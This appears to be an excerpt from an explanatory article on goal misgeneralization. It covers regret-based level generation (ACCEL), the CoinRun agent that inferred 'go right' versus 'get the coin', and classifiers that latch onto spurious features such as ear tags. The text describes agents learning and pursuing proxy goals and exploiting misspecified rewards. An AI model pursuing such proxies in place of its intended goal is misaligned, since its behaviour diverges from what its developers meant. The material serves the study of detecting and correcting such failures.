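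Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, describe the same weakness and propose another estimate. It uses the agent's predictions of its future reward, and gives a level a high score if the agent's prospects looked good at some point and then got worse. This improved all the regret-based methods they tested. But an agent can be too optimistic about an impossible level, so they give a score of zero to any level it has never solved. They were trying to improve skill on difficult levels, and this rule could be a problem for correcting goals, because an agent that always pursues a proxy might never solve a level that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. The method would then ignore that level.

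The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels it selects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that rewards may be misspecified in unusual situations. Since the method calculates regret from the training reward, it could concentrate training on levels where that reward is wrong, which is another reason to audit the reward first.

Even with correct rewards, the adversary can only choose levels that it can sample or make. When the original mix had no distinguishing levels, the main version of ACCEL couldn't create any, and its agents learned the wrong goal. Agents learned the right goal from the same starting mix when they were trained with a version whose edits could move the cheese freely or change whether keys or chests were scarce.

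### Rivals without a distinguishing case

No test of what a model has learned can reveal a rival function unless a person or a search produces an input on which the rival and the intended function give different outputs.

A search can supply the input without being given the right answer. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained with the coin at the end of each level and then explored new levels without receiving any rewards. From what it found, it produced two hypotheses, that the reward was for getting the coin and that it was for going right. A person could pick the correct hypothesis by looking at an image for each, and the agent then trained on the reward it had inferred. The person had to recognize the right goal but didn't have to think of the alternative. The new levels had to separate the coin from the right-hand end, because otherwise the two hypotheses would have been indistinguishable.

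The balanced photographs have the same weakness. Suppose every cow in the project came from a farm and wore an ear tag, and no camel did. A classifier that relied only on ear tags would score 100% in training, on fresh photographs and on balanced backgrounds, because a cow pasted onto sand keeps its tag. The labels would pass the audit, and classifiers trained from different seeds would agree. The developer would find the mistake only after someone thought to test a photograph of a cow without a tag.
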